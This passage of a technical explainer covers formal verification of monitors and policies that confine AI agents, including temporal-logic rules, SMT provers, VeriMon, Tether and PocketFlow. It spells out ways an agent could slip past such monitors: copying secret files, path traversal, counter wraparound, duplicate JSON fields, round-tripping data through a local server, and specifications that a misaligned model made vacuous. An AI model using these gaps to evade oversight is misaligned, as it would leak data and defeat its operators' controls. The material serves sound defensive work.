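The box now applies only to sendOut, so the formula means "if every event in the run is a send to an unapproved host, then the agent has not read a secret file by the first event". If some event is not such a send, the condition is false and the rule holds. If every event is such a send, the first event is not a read, so the rule still holds. No trace can violate the rule, which makes it a tautology. The specification's author can detect this by using a solver to check whether any trace violates the rule.

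The third fault is a rule that is too weak. With ● for "at the previous event", an author might write:

□ (sendOut → ¬ ● readSecret)

This rule forbids a send only when it comes immediately after a secret read. It blocks read(payroll.csv), send(paste.net), so it is neither vacuous nor tautological. But if the agent reads notes.txt in between, it can still send the payroll data. No test of the formula alone can find this fault, because someone could have intended exactly this rule. The author has to compare the formula with something else, such as a second version of the rule or an example of what it should forbid.

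Rules can also be too strict. If the author types "and" instead of the arrow, the formula requires every event to be a send to an unapproved host, and the monitor blocks the first file the agent tries to read. Somebody will notice this mistake within minutes, whereas a rule that is too weak can stay in place until an agent exploits it.

### An information barrier and three gates

A language model that writes a specification while looking at the code may describe what the code does rather than what it should do. For the payroll monitor, it might write "the monitor allows a send only when its host check succeeds". That is true whatever the host check does, even if it accepts badexample.com.

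Moon and Varshney tried to prevent this when they verified PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. Language models wrote the specification, the formal model and the proof. The step that derived the safety property received a description of the framework's interface and a template for properties, but not the code. A later step had access to the code but could not weaken the property. Moon and Varshney call this an information barrier.

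Each specification then had to pass three gates before the final attempt at verification.

- Resolution: Dafny must be able to parse the files and check their types within 30 seconds.
- Vacuity: the pipeline strips the proof's invariant (a statement that holds at the start of a run and after every step) down to a basic condition that the data is well formed, and empties the proofs of the supporting lemmas. Verification must now fail. If it succeeds, the specification demanded nothing that the missing parts had supplied.
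- Discrimination: a language model introduces a plausible modelling error into the proof file, and verification must fail again. If it succeeds, the specification cannot tell a faithful model from a faulty one.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times, on two agents. Every specification passed all three gates, so the experiment doesn't show the gates rejecting a bad one. It also gives little evidence that the barrier was necessary. For the first agent, which read files, the specification written without the barrier contained a few traces of the code, such as citations of source lines, but was not tautological.

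The second agent read documents from an approved list, but the template had fields only for file paths, tool calls and the number of steps. Behind the barrier, the language model recorded each document as a tool call and required it to be on the list of allowed tools, which expressed the right rule using the fields for tool calls. Without the barrier, the language model could see that the code kept documents in a separate field, so it left the list of tool calls empty throughout. The property "every recorded tool call is allowed" was then true because no calls were ever recorded. This specification placed no limit on which documents the agent could read, yet it passed all three gates and the final verification.

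The vacuity gate missed a vacuous rule because it damages the proof's supporting parts but never checks whether the list in the safety property can contain anything. Moon and Varshney propose adding that check, which is the same test as counting readSecret events in the payroll example. The barrier stops the property from copying the code it describes, but a model that has never seen the code can still leave a pair of brackets out of the property.

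### An audit of specifications written by people

Specifications written by people need these checks too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Each problem has an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. An AI system must write its own specification from the English description and prove it equivalent to the reference. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

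Sosso and colleagues ran three coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on every problem. When an agent could not prove the two specifications equivalent, it had to say whether one was wrong or both were defensible readings of the English, and support its answer with an argument or a counterexample. The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

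In the table, a generated specification is "valid" if the agent found it to be an acceptable reading of the English when it later attempted the equivalence proof, and "accepted" if the agent proved it equivalent to the reference. The table combines two runs per agent.

| Agent | Valid, of 161 | Accepted, of 161 | Valid, of 80 with sound references | Accepted, of 80 with sound references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
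| Claude Opus 4.6 | 158 | 62 | 77 | 61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 | 73 | 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 | 63 | 44 |

Claude's specifications were correct for fewer than four problems in ten by the benchmark's own measure, but almost all of them were arguably right. Most of the difference comes from faulty references, which a correct specification cannot match. Some of it would remain even with sound references, because English descriptions often allow more than one reading. For example, one problem specifies dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but leaves unclear whether a single-digit month is acceptable. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write all the admissible readings of 105 unmatched problems, and only 15 of the 290 candidates it produced matched a reference.

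The "valid" column is weaker evidence than the other because the agents judged their own work. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's answers, but the outside review covered only the faults in the references. Those faults are well established, since the other two agents between them also blamed the reference in 77 of the 81 problems that the audit marked as faulty (the 80, plus one with a defective helper function). The high scores also suggest that translation has improved greatly since GPT-4o's results on planning, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

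Many of the faults resemble the mistyped payroll rule. In 15 references, the author wrote "P and Q" where "if P then Q" was needed, and in 12 a missing bracket changed the meaning. Slips specific to writing in Lean account for 48 of the 80 faulty references, and in another 21 the author misread the problem.

Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the faults. Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification in 34 of the 81 faulty problems, GPT-5.4 in 33, and Kimi in 24. Claude succeeded in 13 of the 17 problems where the fault made the specification weaker, but in only 21 of the other 64. This is expected, because a specification that demands too little makes the proof easier, while one that demands too much makes the proof fail, which leads someone to investigate. People who verify a monitor should therefore not take a successful proof as a sign that the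 rule is right.

CLEVER's equivalence theorem requires that a program meets one specification exactly when it meets the other. If no program can meet either, the theorem is true but is no evidence that the specifications agree. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring an example program that provably meets each specification. The corresponding precaution for a monitor is to show at least one useful trace that the rule allows and one harmful trace that it forbids.

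### Asking a solver about a policy

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula is true for some values of its variables. If the rules judge each request separately, the solver can check a property for all requests at once. The formula allow(r) means that the policy allows request r.

- To find out whether the policy allows anything it shouldn't, ask for an r where allow(r) and forbidden(r) are both true.
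- To find out whether a change widens permissions, ask for an r that the new policy allows and the old one does not.
- To find out whether two versions mean the same, ask for an r on which they disagree.

If such a request exists, the solver can return it as a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the proof covers every request the formula can describe.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a tool of this kind for CEL, a language for short conditions. In its example, an AI agent rewrites a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 only in production, to avoid repeating the production check. Suppose the agent writes "production and port 80, or port 443". Because "and" binds more tightly than "or", the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. A request to port 443 outside production is therefore a counterexample to the claim that the two rules are equivalent.

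The second kind of question, whether a change widens permissions, needs more care. Suppose someone replaces the payroll policy's exact match on example.com with the faulty check on how a host's name ends. A solver checking whether this widens permissions could return www.example.com, which the author wanted to allow, or badexample.com, which the author did not. To find only unintended hosts, the author has to state the intended widening, "example.com itself or any name ending in .example.com", and ask for a host that the new policy approves but this description excludes. The solver can then return badexample.com but not www.example.com.

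NVIDIA provides a policy prover with OpenShell, its software for running agents in sandboxes, which are environments with limited access to the outside. NVIDIA says the prover checks whether "modeled permissions" stay within boundaries that the operator defines. According to the documentation of OPP, which applies the SMT solver Z3 to OpenShell policies, this is worth doing because each layer of protection may work correctly while the combination lets something through. OPP therefore takes as input the sandbox policy, a description of what the agent's credentials authorise, and a list of what each program in the sandbox can do.

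A query with the same three inputs is small enough to work by hand. Suppose an operator wants an agent to read a code repository but never change it. The sandbox has two programs, curl and git. The policy lets curl send only read requests, but it lets git's traffic through without inspecting it. The agent's access token authorises both reading and writing, and both programs can do both. With p for the program and a for the action:

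- Policy(p, a): (p = curl and a = read) or p = git
- Token(a): a = read or a = write
- Can(p, a): true for both programs and both actions

The property fails if some p and a satisfy all of Policy(p, a), Token(a), Can(p, a) and a = write. Setting a to write makes the first half of the policy false, because that half requires a read, so p must be git. Token(write) and Can(git, write) are both true, so the formula has a solution, and the agent can change the repository by pushing with git. If the operator replaces the token with a read-only one, Token(write) becomes false, no solution remains, and the property holds for every request in the model.

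ShoreGuard's *policy prover*, made by a third party, offers four ready-made questions, including whether data can be sent to a destination not on the approved list. It reports SAT, for "satisfiable", when it finds a way to break the property being checked, and UNSAT when the property holds. Someone new to solvers could easily read these results backwards.

The solver's answer can be wrong if its inputs are wrong. If the list of program abilities omitted git's ability to write, the query above would have no solution even with the original token, and the operator would get a proof that the repository was safe. The solver likewise tries the payroll rule's flag session.readSecret as both true and false, but does not check that the flag is set correctly. A policy language may also have features that the prover does not handle. Development notes for OpenShell describe an experimental check against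 a maximum policy and list several features that it cannot analyse, including rules that deny access and controls on MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools. NVIDIA says that the sandbox's supervisor can enforce policy on MCP traffic, so at that stage enforcement covered more than the check could analyse. The notes say that the check fails closed on such features, withholding approval when it cannot analyse them, which is much safer than ignoring them.

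### Examples that people can judge

Every check so far compares the rule with something a person supplied, such as a template, a reference or a boundary. Someone must still decide whether the rule is the one they want, and reading the formula is a poor way to do it. CLEVER was written by people who knew Lean, yet it was published with faulty specifications for half of its problems. Those people agreed with every fault that Sosso and colleagues described to them. They were given explanations of the faults, so this was not a clean test, but it suggests that people recognise a mistake more easily in a specific case than in a formula. Examples can help the translator as well. Working from one English description alone, GPT-5.4 made the same mistake as the reference, and exposed it only in a later run that included test cases.

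For the payroll rule, the specification writer could show the manager who owns the data a few short traces and ask which ones the monitor should block. The manager doesn't need to know formal logic to answer. The table compares the manager's answers with the results of three versions of the rule.

| Trace | Manager | Original rule | Rule without brackets | "Previous event" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
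| read(notes.txt), send(paste.net) | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| read(payroll.csv), send(paste.net) | block | block | allow | block |
| read(payroll.csv), read(notes.txt), send(paste.net) | block | block | allow | allow |
| copy(payroll.csv, draft.txt), read(draft.txt), send(paste.net) | block | allow | allow | allow |

The second trace exposes the missing brackets, and the third exposes the weak rule. A solver could find both by searching for short runs on which two versions of the rule disagree. It could not find the last trace, which shows the copying gap in the original rule, because all three versions allow it, so a person has to supply that example.

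Some disagreements have no correct answer, so a tool cannot settle them. In 13 of CLEVER's problems, the reference was sound, but every specification that Claude wrote either followed a different reading or had a fault. The payroll rule leaves similar choices open, such as whether the ban on sending should end when the user gives the agent an unrelated task. A solver can produce a trace on which the two readings differ, but the manager has to choose between them.

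Tools can also reduce what a person has to review. ClauZ3, a small open-source project, has an agent write its plan as a program, proves guarantees about the program, and asks the user to accept those guarantees instead of reading every branch. One guarantee might be that the program emails nobody except bob@example.com. A user can judge that in seconds, but must also notice what the guarantees leave out. This one does not restrict what the email contains, so the program could still send Bob the payroll.

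## Proving the monitor sound

Once people settle on a rule, they can try to prove that a monitor enforces it. "Formally verified" may refer to any of three theorems, each about a different part of the system.

- Engine correctness concerns the program that evaluates rules. For every rule in its language and every trace, the engine reports a violation exactly when the trace breaks the rule.
- Policy safety concerns one policy and one outcome that must never happen. No sequence of actions that the policy allows, however long, leads to that outcome.
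- Containment concerns the agent framework, the software that carries out the actions a language model proposes. Whatever the model proposes, every effect the framework produces satisfies the policy.

Any of these can hold without the others. If the payroll rule is missing its brackets, a correct engine will apply the faulty rule and allow every leak. A policy that provably excludes leaks gives no protection if the engine evaluates it wrongly. Even a correct policy and a correct engine are useless if the framework sends a message before calling the monitor.

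### An engine that is correct for every rule

VeriMon, one of the monitors that Kekatos and colleagues ran on recorded attacks, has a proof of engine correctness. In 2019, Joshua Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, built it in the proof assistant Isabelle and proved it correct for a large part of MFOTL. (Joshua Schneider is not the Schneider who worked out which policies a monitor can enforce.)

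VeriMon takes a formula and a stream of time-stamped events. It returns every position at which the formula is true, with the values of the variables that make it true. To find violations, people give it the negation of their rule. For the payroll rule with releases, the negation is:

sendOut(h) ∧ ⧫ readSecret(f) ∧ ¬ ⧫[0,24] released(f)

Suppose VeriMon returns position 7 with h = paste.net and f = payroll.csv. Then event 7 was a send to paste.net by an agent that had read payroll.csv, and nobody had released that file in the preceding 24 hours.

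The engine keeps a table of values for each part of the formula and combines the tables with database operations. Here the tables would list the unapproved hosts that the agent is contacting now, the secret files it has read, and the recent releases. The engine joins the hosts with the secret files to get every host–file pair, then removes the pairs whose file appears among the releases. Any remaining pair is a violation.

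This method works only if every table is finite. The formula ¬readSecret(f) is true of the infinitely many file names that the agent hasn't read, so its table would be infinite. The proof therefore covers only formulas that pass a syntactic test. For example, a negated part must normally appear alongside a positive part that supplies its variables, as in the earlier formula, and every "until" needs a deadline. The test applies to the formula that the engine receives, which is the negation of the rule, so the rule's author has to check that negation.

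To state the theorem, write π for the events received so far and σ for an infinite trace that begins with π. Let sat(σ, v, k, φ) mean that the formula φ is true at position k of σ when its variables have the values v. Call position k settled once the engine has received enough events to evaluate φ there. Then define:

verdicts(φ, π) = all pairs (k, v) where k is settled and sat(σ, v, k, φ) holds for every σ that begins with π

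Schneider and colleagues proved that the following holds for every formula φ that passes the test and every π whose time stamps never decrease:

output(φ, π) = verdicts(φ, π)

The engine reports exactly the results that no later event could change. Every result it reports is therefore genuine, which the paper calls soundness, and it eventually reports every result shared by all continuations of the events so far, which the paper calls completeness.

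The terms "soundness" and "completeness" can mislead here because VeriMon's versions describe the violations it reports. Soundness means that it raises no false alarms, which a transparent monitor needs. Completeness means that it misses no violations, which a monitor needs to be sound in the usual sense of letting only compliant traces through.

The word "eventually" also matters for a monitor that has to block actions, because it can delay the verdict. In one of the paper's examples, every event of one kind needs a matching event one or two time units later. An event at time 1 has no match, but the engine reports this only when the event at time 5 arrives. If a formula refers only to the past, as the payroll rule does, the engine decides each position as soon as it receives the event, so a gate in front of the agent's tools could consult the engine before releasing each action.

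The proof is an induction over the events received. Its invariant is that each stored table contains exactly the values that satisfy the corresponding part of the formula at the position the table describes. The invariant holds at the start because a new engine has stored nothing. The researchers then proved, for each operator of the logic, that processing another event preserves it. The definitions and proofs take about 3,000 lines.

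Schneider and colleagues then compared VeriMon with two unverified monitors, MonPoly and DejaVu, on randomly generated formulas and event streams. In some corner cases, both older tools departed from the standard meaning of the logic. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Schneider and Traytel, describes the results as several errors in optimised but unverified tools. MonPoly implements an algorithm that Basin helped to publish, so expertise in the logic was not enough to prevent such errors.

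The verified monitor was slower. On one formula with past and future operators, VeriMon processed about 4,000 events a second and MonPoly 23,000, although either rate is ample for an agent. Basin, Dardinier and colleagues later extended the proof in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* to cover regular expressions, aggregations such as sums, and faster ways of joining tables.

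*Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules* (2022) added definitions that refer to themselves. These might solve the copying problem in the payroll example. A rule writer could define a tainted file as one that is labelled secret or that the agent copied earlier from a tainted file, which would cover chains of copies of any length.

Another approach is to check each verdict instead of verifying the monitor itself. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2024) presents a verified program that checks the proof a monitor attaches to each verdict. If the monitor made a mistake, the checker would reject the resulting proof.

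VeriMon's theorem still depends on several assumptions. The formula must match its author's intent. The parsers for the formula and the event log come from MonPoly and are unverified, as are about 130 lines of code that connect them to the proved algorithm. Time stamps must never decrease, but they could if two machines with different clocks send events to one monitor. VeriMon only reports violations, so other software has to refuse the action. After a refusal, that software must restore VeriMon's previous state, or the blocked action will remain in the history as if it had happened.

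### The induction for the payroll rule

Policy safety is easiest to see in the one-bit monitor, whose proof fits on a page. Let t be the trace of events that the monitor has allowed so far. We want to show that t never contains a read of a secret file followed by a send to an unapproved host.

A direct induction on this statement fails. Suppose t complies with the rule and the agent now asks to send something to paste.net. The monitor decides by looking at b, but the fact that t complies says nothing about b. As far as the proof can tell, b might be 0 even though the agent has read the payroll. The proof needs a stronger statement, which connects the bit to the history:

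b = 1 if and only if t contains read(f) for some f ∈ Secret

At the start, t is empty and b is 0, so the invariant holds. We assume it holds for t and consider the next event.

- On read(f) with f ∈ Secret, the monitor sets b to 1, and t now contains a secret read. Both sides of the invariant are true.
- On read(f) with f ∉ Secret, b stays as it was, and so does the answer to whether t contains a secret read.
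- On send(h), b stays as it was. If the monitor allows the event, t gains a send, which is not a read. If the monitor blocks it, t does not change.
- On any other event, b stays as it was and t gains no secret read.

The invariant therefore holds after every event, and soundness follows from it. Suppose that an allowed trace t contains read(f) with f ∈ Secret, and later send(h). Just before the send, the trace contained a secret read, so b was 1 by the invariant. The monitor allows a send only if b = 0 or h ∈ Approved, so h must be in Approved.

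This argument uses only half of the invariant, that b is 1 after a secret read. The other half, that b is 1 only after a secret read, gives transparency. When the monitor blocks a send, h is unapproved and b is 1, so the agent has read a secret file and the send would have broken the rule. If b started at 1, the monitor would still be sound, but the second half of the invariant would fail, and the monitor would block harmless messages from the first event onwards.

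The faulty model that updates b one event late fails in the first case of the induction, because t contains a secret read while b is still 0. A person can check four cases like these by hand, but a machine check is much more useful for a policy with dozens of rules and many kinds of action, which has far more cases.

The theorem assumes that Secret contains every file it should and that the monitor receives every read and send. It also does not close the copying gap in the rule.

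### Tether's state and rules

Tether, the monitor for shell commands, has the same kind of proof for a much larger policy. Sistla and colleagues describe Tether's state as three components, S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩.

- T is the label on the agent's working memory. It starts at the lowest level.
- P is the agent's privilege, either User or Admin.
- σ gives a label to each attribute of each resource, such as the content of a file or the data at a network address.

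In the policy the researchers tested, a label has two parts. Confidentiality runs from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and integrity is either Trusted or Untrusted. The notation x ⊑ y means that x is no more restrictive than y, and x ⊔ y is the least restrictive label that covers both. T.C is the confidentiality part of the label T.

A transition function δ(S, a) gives the new state after action a. There are 11 kinds of action, including these:

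| Action | Effect on the state |
|---|---|
| read(r, k) | T becomes T ⊔ σ(r, k) |
| write(r, k) | σ(r, k) becomes σ(r, k) ⊔ T |
| copy(src, d) | d's content takes the label of src's content, joined with a label from d's folder |
| delete(r) | All labels on r return to the lowest level |
| sendNet(h), uploadNet(src, h) | No change |
| escalatePrivilege(p) | P becomes p |

T serves the same purpose as the bit b but has several levels instead of two. No action lowers it. Copying a file gives the copy the same label without raising T, because the agent has not seen the contents.

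Each rule applies to one kind of action and allows it if a condition on the state is true, or denies it otherwise. Several rules may apply to the same action, and Tether then combines them by "deny overrides". The policy denies the action if any applicable rule denies it, and allows it if at least one applies and none denies it. If no rule applies, a default decides, which in the tested policy is to allow. Writing Π(S, a) for the decision, the monitored step is:

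- δ(S, a) if Π(S, a) = allow
- S if Π(S, a) = deny

A policy can also include other policies. If it requires another policy, both must allow an action. If it grants another policy, the granted policy can permit an action only when none of the main policy's own rules applies. Sistla and colleagues proved four theorems about this language in Lean that hold for every policy and every system of labels.

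- Adding local rules to a policy never reverses a denial by an existing local rule.
- If a required policy denies an action, the whole policy denies it.
- Changing the order of rules or included policies changes no decision.
- A denied action leaves the state unchanged.

The theorem on required policies is probably the most useful. A company could write one policy for all its agents and require it everywhere, knowing that no project's own rules can weaken it. The theorem on denied actions follows immediately from the definition of the monitored step. None of the four theorems shows that any particular policy is safe, since all of them hold even for a policy that has no rules and allows everything by default.

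### Two invariants of a 24-rule policy

For a particular policy, the user has to state what must never happen. A query in Tether consists of a policy Π, a starting state S₀ and a description of bad states. Write exec(S₀, ā) for the state after a sequence of actions ā under the policy. The policy is safe when:

for every finite sequence ā, exec(S₀, ā) is not a bad state

The query can also cover every starting state that meets a given condition. Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants this way for their 24-rule policy. Some concern privileges, system files and blocked hosts, and the two below concern confidential data.

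"No secret access" means that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's working memory. Its first part, about labels, is that if T.C ⊑ Sensitive at the start, then T.C ⊑ Sensitive at the end. The proof is by induction. Only reading a resource and receiving data from the network change T, and the policy allows either only if the data is at most Sensitive. Joining two labels that are at most Sensitive gives a label that is also at most Sensitive.

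Labels could satisfy this statement and still be wrong. Suppose the transition function did not pass on the label when the agent copied a file. The agent could then copy a Secret file and read the copy while T stayed Public. The invariant therefore has a second part, that no data which starts as Secret flows into the agent's memory. The researchers define "flows" using only the actions, not T or σ. Proving this part requires a link between labels and data, for example that anything containing data from a Secret file is labeled Secret.

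"No exfiltration" is closer to the payroll rule. Data that starts as Secret can reach only local hosts, and data that starts as Sensitive can reach only local hosts and the application's own services, such as its database. Under this policy, payroll.csv should be labeled Sensitive, because the agent may read it but not send it outside.

Suppose the agent copies payroll.csv to draft.txt and tries to upload the copy to paste.net. The copy is labeled Sensitive. The policy allows an upload to an outside host only if (T ⊔ σ(draft.txt)).C ⊑ Internal, so it denies this one. The theorem covers any number of copies, as well as data the agent reads and then writes elsewhere.

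The published definitions seem to leave one route open. Uploading a file changes no labels, and the policy allows even Secret files to go to local hosts. Suppose a local server stores files and has the default label, Public. The agent could upload payroll.csv to it and download the file again as draft.txt. The new copy would get the server's Public label, so the policy would let the agent send it to paste.net. The theorem can still be true only if its definition of flow does not cover data that goes into a host and out again. An operator could close this route by labelling the server Sensitive from the start.

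Some of the seven invariants also depend on lists that an operator has to fill in. One guarantees that no data reaches a host on the blocklist, but the published policy's default blocklist is empty. The default list of hosts declared for a task matches every host. Until the operator changes these lists, the invariants that depend on them are true but forbid nothing.

The proof also assumes that someone gives each file the right initial label and that Tether infers the right actions from what a command does. The policy has no action for releasing data, because the researchers' tests did not need one. An agent that has read the payroll therefore cannot send anything to an outside host for the rest of the run, even with its user's consent. Sistla and colleagues say a release action would be easy to add. The exfiltration theorem would then need an exception for released data, and someone would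 have to check it.

### Proofs that a language model writes

Sistla and colleagues had a language model write the proofs, even though the software being verified is meant to control language models. The model does not have to be trustworthy, because a small program in Lean called the kernel checks every step of each proof. The kernel rejects a proof that contains an error, whether the error is accidental or deliberate, so a bad proof can waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

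The model can also look for a counterexample by proposing a sequence of actions that should reach a bad state. Running the sequence through the policy shows whether it does. If the model finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, we still don't know whether the policy is safe, because a failed proof attempt does not show that the policy is unsafe.

People still have to make sure the model proves the intended theorem. A model with access to the whole file might prove a weaker theorem under the same name, add the conclusion as an axiom, or use `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A reviewer should lock the policy, the definition of a step and the bad states before the model starts, then have Lean list the axioms the finished proof uses. The list will show any added axioms and any use of `sorry`.

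No kernel can check whether the statement is the one people wanted, so a language model that writes specifications needs much closer supervision than one that writes proofs. Sistla and colleagues also used a language model to draft and revise the policy. After each revision, they tested the policy on recorded runs and checked the invariants again. This division of labour is sensible because people can concentrate on seven statements about outcomes while the model rewrites 24 rules, but it works only as far as those statements cover what people care about.

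### A framework that obeys the policy whatever the model proposes

Tether's invariants describe what happens when every action passes through the policy and every denial takes effect. Moon and Varshney set out to prove that an agent framework meets both conditions. They treat the language model as an arbitrary source of actions and examine what the framework does with each one.

The notation s —a/e→ s′ describes a step in which the model proposes action a in state s, the framework emits event e, and the state becomes s′. The event is the effect that leaves the framework. If the framework rejects the action, the event stands for no effect. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on each step.

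The proof compares two systems. The abstract system M describes what a safe framework may do, and should be short enough for a person to review. The concrete system I describes how the framework works, including its loops and counters. I refines M when there is a relation R between their states and a relation Q between their events that meet three conditions:

- Initial states: R relates the initial state of M to the initial state of I.
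- Matching steps: whenever R relates s_M to s_I, and I can take a step s_I —a/e_I→ s_I′, M can take a step s_M —a/e_M→ s_M′ with the same action. R relates the new states, and Q relates the events.
- Preserved safety: for every such pair of steps, if M's step satisfies its policy Π_M, then I's step satisfies its policy Π_I.

For example, let M store the full list of past events and allow send(h) only if the list contains no secret read or h is approved. Let I be the one-bit monitor. R relates a list to 1 if the list contains a secret read and to 0 otherwise, and Q relates each event only to itself.

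The initial states match because the empty list corresponds to b = 0. Checking that every step matches takes the same four cases as the earlier induction. For the last condition, let Π_M require an approved host for any send after a secret read, and let Π_I require an approved host for any send while b is 1. If b is 1, the list contains a secret read, so Π_M implies Π_I.

Now suppose the concrete system accepts any host whose name ends in example.com. After a secret read, it can send to badexample.com, but M has no matching step, so the refinement proof fails. Attempting the proof can expose a mistake in the concrete system, as long as the description of that system includes the mistake.

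The containment theorem has two premises.

- Every step of M satisfies Π_M, for every sequence of actions that the language model could propose.
- I refines M.

The conclusion is that for every way of choosing actions, every run of I satisfies the following at every position i:

Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

The proof starts with an arbitrary run of I. The initial states of M and I match, so the condition on matching steps gives a step of M for each step of I in turn. These steps form a run of M with the same proposed actions. M is safe for every sequence of actions, so each step of this run satisfies Π_M. By the condition on preserved safety, each matching step of I is also safe.

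In this proof, the language model is only the source of the actions aᵢ. The proof holds whether the model chooses them at random, based on the whole history, or on an attacker's instructions.

Like soundness, the theorem limits what the framework may do but does not require it to do anything useful.

### PocketFlow in Dafny

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, the small framework they had also used to test their pipeline for writing specifications. A PocketFlow program is a graph of tasks. Each task returns a label, and the framework follows the connection with that label to the next task. The researchers verified this loop for an interface with four kinds of action. The policy has three parts:

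- The agent may read only files under a chosen workspace folder.
- It may call only tools on an approved list.
- It may not exceed a fixed number of steps.

Dafny checks one lemma for the initial states and another for a single step, then combines them into a theorem about whole runs. As in the payroll example, the policy alone was too weak for the induction, so the invariant also states, among other things, that the length of the recorded history matches the step counter. Checking the proof took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph, so repeating the check after every change would be practical.

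The published theorem expresses the restriction on files as a condition that each recorded path starts with the name of the workspace folder. If paths are plain text and nothing simplifies them first, some paths that meet this condition lead outside the folder. With the workspace /home/agent/work, one such path is /home/agent/work/../payroll.csv. Another is /home/agent/workers/payroll.csv, which is in a different folder whose name begins with the same letters. The proof would still be valid, because the weakness is in the policy.

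Moon and Varshney identify three ways a deployed system could still fail. The refinement proof might fail, which Dafny detects. Dafny does not detect the other two: some real effect might bypass the modelled events, or the policy might not express what people intended.

### Independence from alignment

Moon and Varshney claim that their guarantee is independent of alignment, meaning it holds whether or not the language model has good aims. This is true of the theorem itself, because the proof works for any sequence of actions. Methods that depend on training the model or reading its reasoning cannot offer that independence.

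The soundness claim is harder to maintain for a deployed system, because the theorem then holds only if every outside effect also passes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity. They argue that the match between the formal description and the running software is a property of ordinary code and does not weaken as models improve.

A more capable model is more likely to find existing flaws in the code, especially if it is hostile and searches for them. If an agent uses a flaw in the operating system to open its own network connection, effect exclusivity is false for that run. An equally capable but well-behaved model might not have exploited the flaw. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which reduces this risk, but the theorem does not cover the sandbox itself.

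Alignment also matters for actions that the policy permits, because an agent with an approved email tool can still write a dishonest email. The researchers say explicitly that their method does not cover such harms, and they describe it as a complement to others.

How much harm remains possible under the theorem depends on which actions the interface permits. If an agent can only read files in one folder and look up the weather, the theorem rules out a great deal. If it can also run shell commands, the framework can check that the shell tool is on the permitted list, but the commands themselves can do almost anything. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that with a general shell action, the guarantee is only as strong as the controls on the shell itself. Many coding agents need such an action, so for them the theorem would add little without a monitor such as Tether underneath.

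Less obviously, the guarantee also depends on how the researchers produced the proof, because language models wrote the safety property and the formal model as well as the proof steps. Dafny checks the steps, but no mechanical check establishes that the property is strong enough or that the formal model describes the framework accurately. A misaligned language model could deliberately make a property meaningless, as one apparently did by accident in the run that left the list of tool calls empty. Unless people review the specification, the guarantee therefore depends on the aims of the language model that wrote it, though not on the aims of the model that acts.

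Moon and Varshney state that the theorem is about the concrete system I, not the Python program that runs. They connect the proof to the Python version compiled from their Dafny code, so a company that installs the original PocketFlow gets no guarantee from the proof.

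## Deriving the running code from the proved model

Compiling the proved code, as with PocketFlow, is one of several ways to derive the running monitor from the proved one. All of them remove the need to keep a model and a program consistent by hand, but each relies on unproved components.

### Numbers, sets and parsers

Suppose the payroll monitor counts secret reads instead of storing the bit b, so that an auditor can see how many there were. In the model, the count n is a natural number that starts at 0 and increases by one with each secret read. The monitor allows send(h) if n = 0 or h ∈ Approved. The earlier soundness proof still works, with "n > 0" in place of "b = 1".

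Natural numbers have no upper limit, but C integers have a fixed size. If the programmer stores n as an unsigned 8-bit integer, it ranges from 0 to 255, and adding one to 255 gives 0. An agent that reads payroll.csv 256 times therefore returns n to 0 and can send the file to paste.net. With 32 bits, the agent would need about 4.3 billion reads, which would take a script in a loop a long time but is still possible.

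The program can also implement a set incorrectly. Suppose the company's file server ignores case in file names, so the model treats Payroll.csv and payroll.csv as the same member of Secret. The program keeps Secret in a hash table, which computes a number from each name to decide where to store it. If the programmer ignores case when comparing names but not when computing the number, a lookup for Payroll.csv will probably search the wrong place for payroll.csv, find nothing, and leave n at 0.

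Finally, someone has to write the wrapper code that turns text into events. Suppose tool calls arrive in JSON, a text format made of named fields. One call contains the field "path" twice, first with the value notes.txt and then with payroll.csv. JSON parsers differ in which value they keep. If the wrapper keeps the first and the tool keeps the last, the monitor receives read(notes.txt) while the tool opens payroll.csv.

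The soundness theorem remains true in all these cases, because it concerns unlimited numbers, mathematical sets and events that have already been parsed.

### Running the proved definition itself

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a monitor written in Lean can run unchanged, as Tether does. Lean's evaluator applies the proved definitions to each action the agent takes.

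The counter cannot wrap here, because Lean's natural numbers are unlimited in the running program as well as in the proof. The hash-table fault is also hard to introduce, because Lean's library theorems about what a lookup returns apply only if someone has proved that equal keys get equal hashes. The JSON fault can still occur, since the proof doesn't cover the text the events came from.

The trusted base includes Lean's compiler and runtime. In a proof, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, but a running Lean program uses a fast library for large integers, and no proof shows that the library matches this definition. Lean also lets a programmer attach a faster implementation to a definition without proving that the two agree. Anyone reviewing such a monitor should search its source for these unproved replacements.

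Upkeep is about as low as it can be, because there is only one definition and changing it requires only that the proofs pass again. Speed is less certain. Sistla and colleagues say that tracing system calls was one thing that slowed their experiments, but they do not report a separate time for Lean's evaluator. For heavier loads, they suggest writing a second monitor in a language such as Rust and testing it against the Lean definition, as Amazon does with Cedar.

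### Compiling the definition to an ordinary language

Isabelle and Rocq can translate functions defined in a proof into OCaml and similar languages through a process called extraction. The translator discards the proofs, which don't affect what a function returns, and rewrites each function and data type in the new language. VeriMon uses extraction to turn its proved algorithm into running code. The result is a normal program that other software can call, but the translator itself is usually unproved, so it is part of the trusted base, along with the OCaml compiler and runtime.

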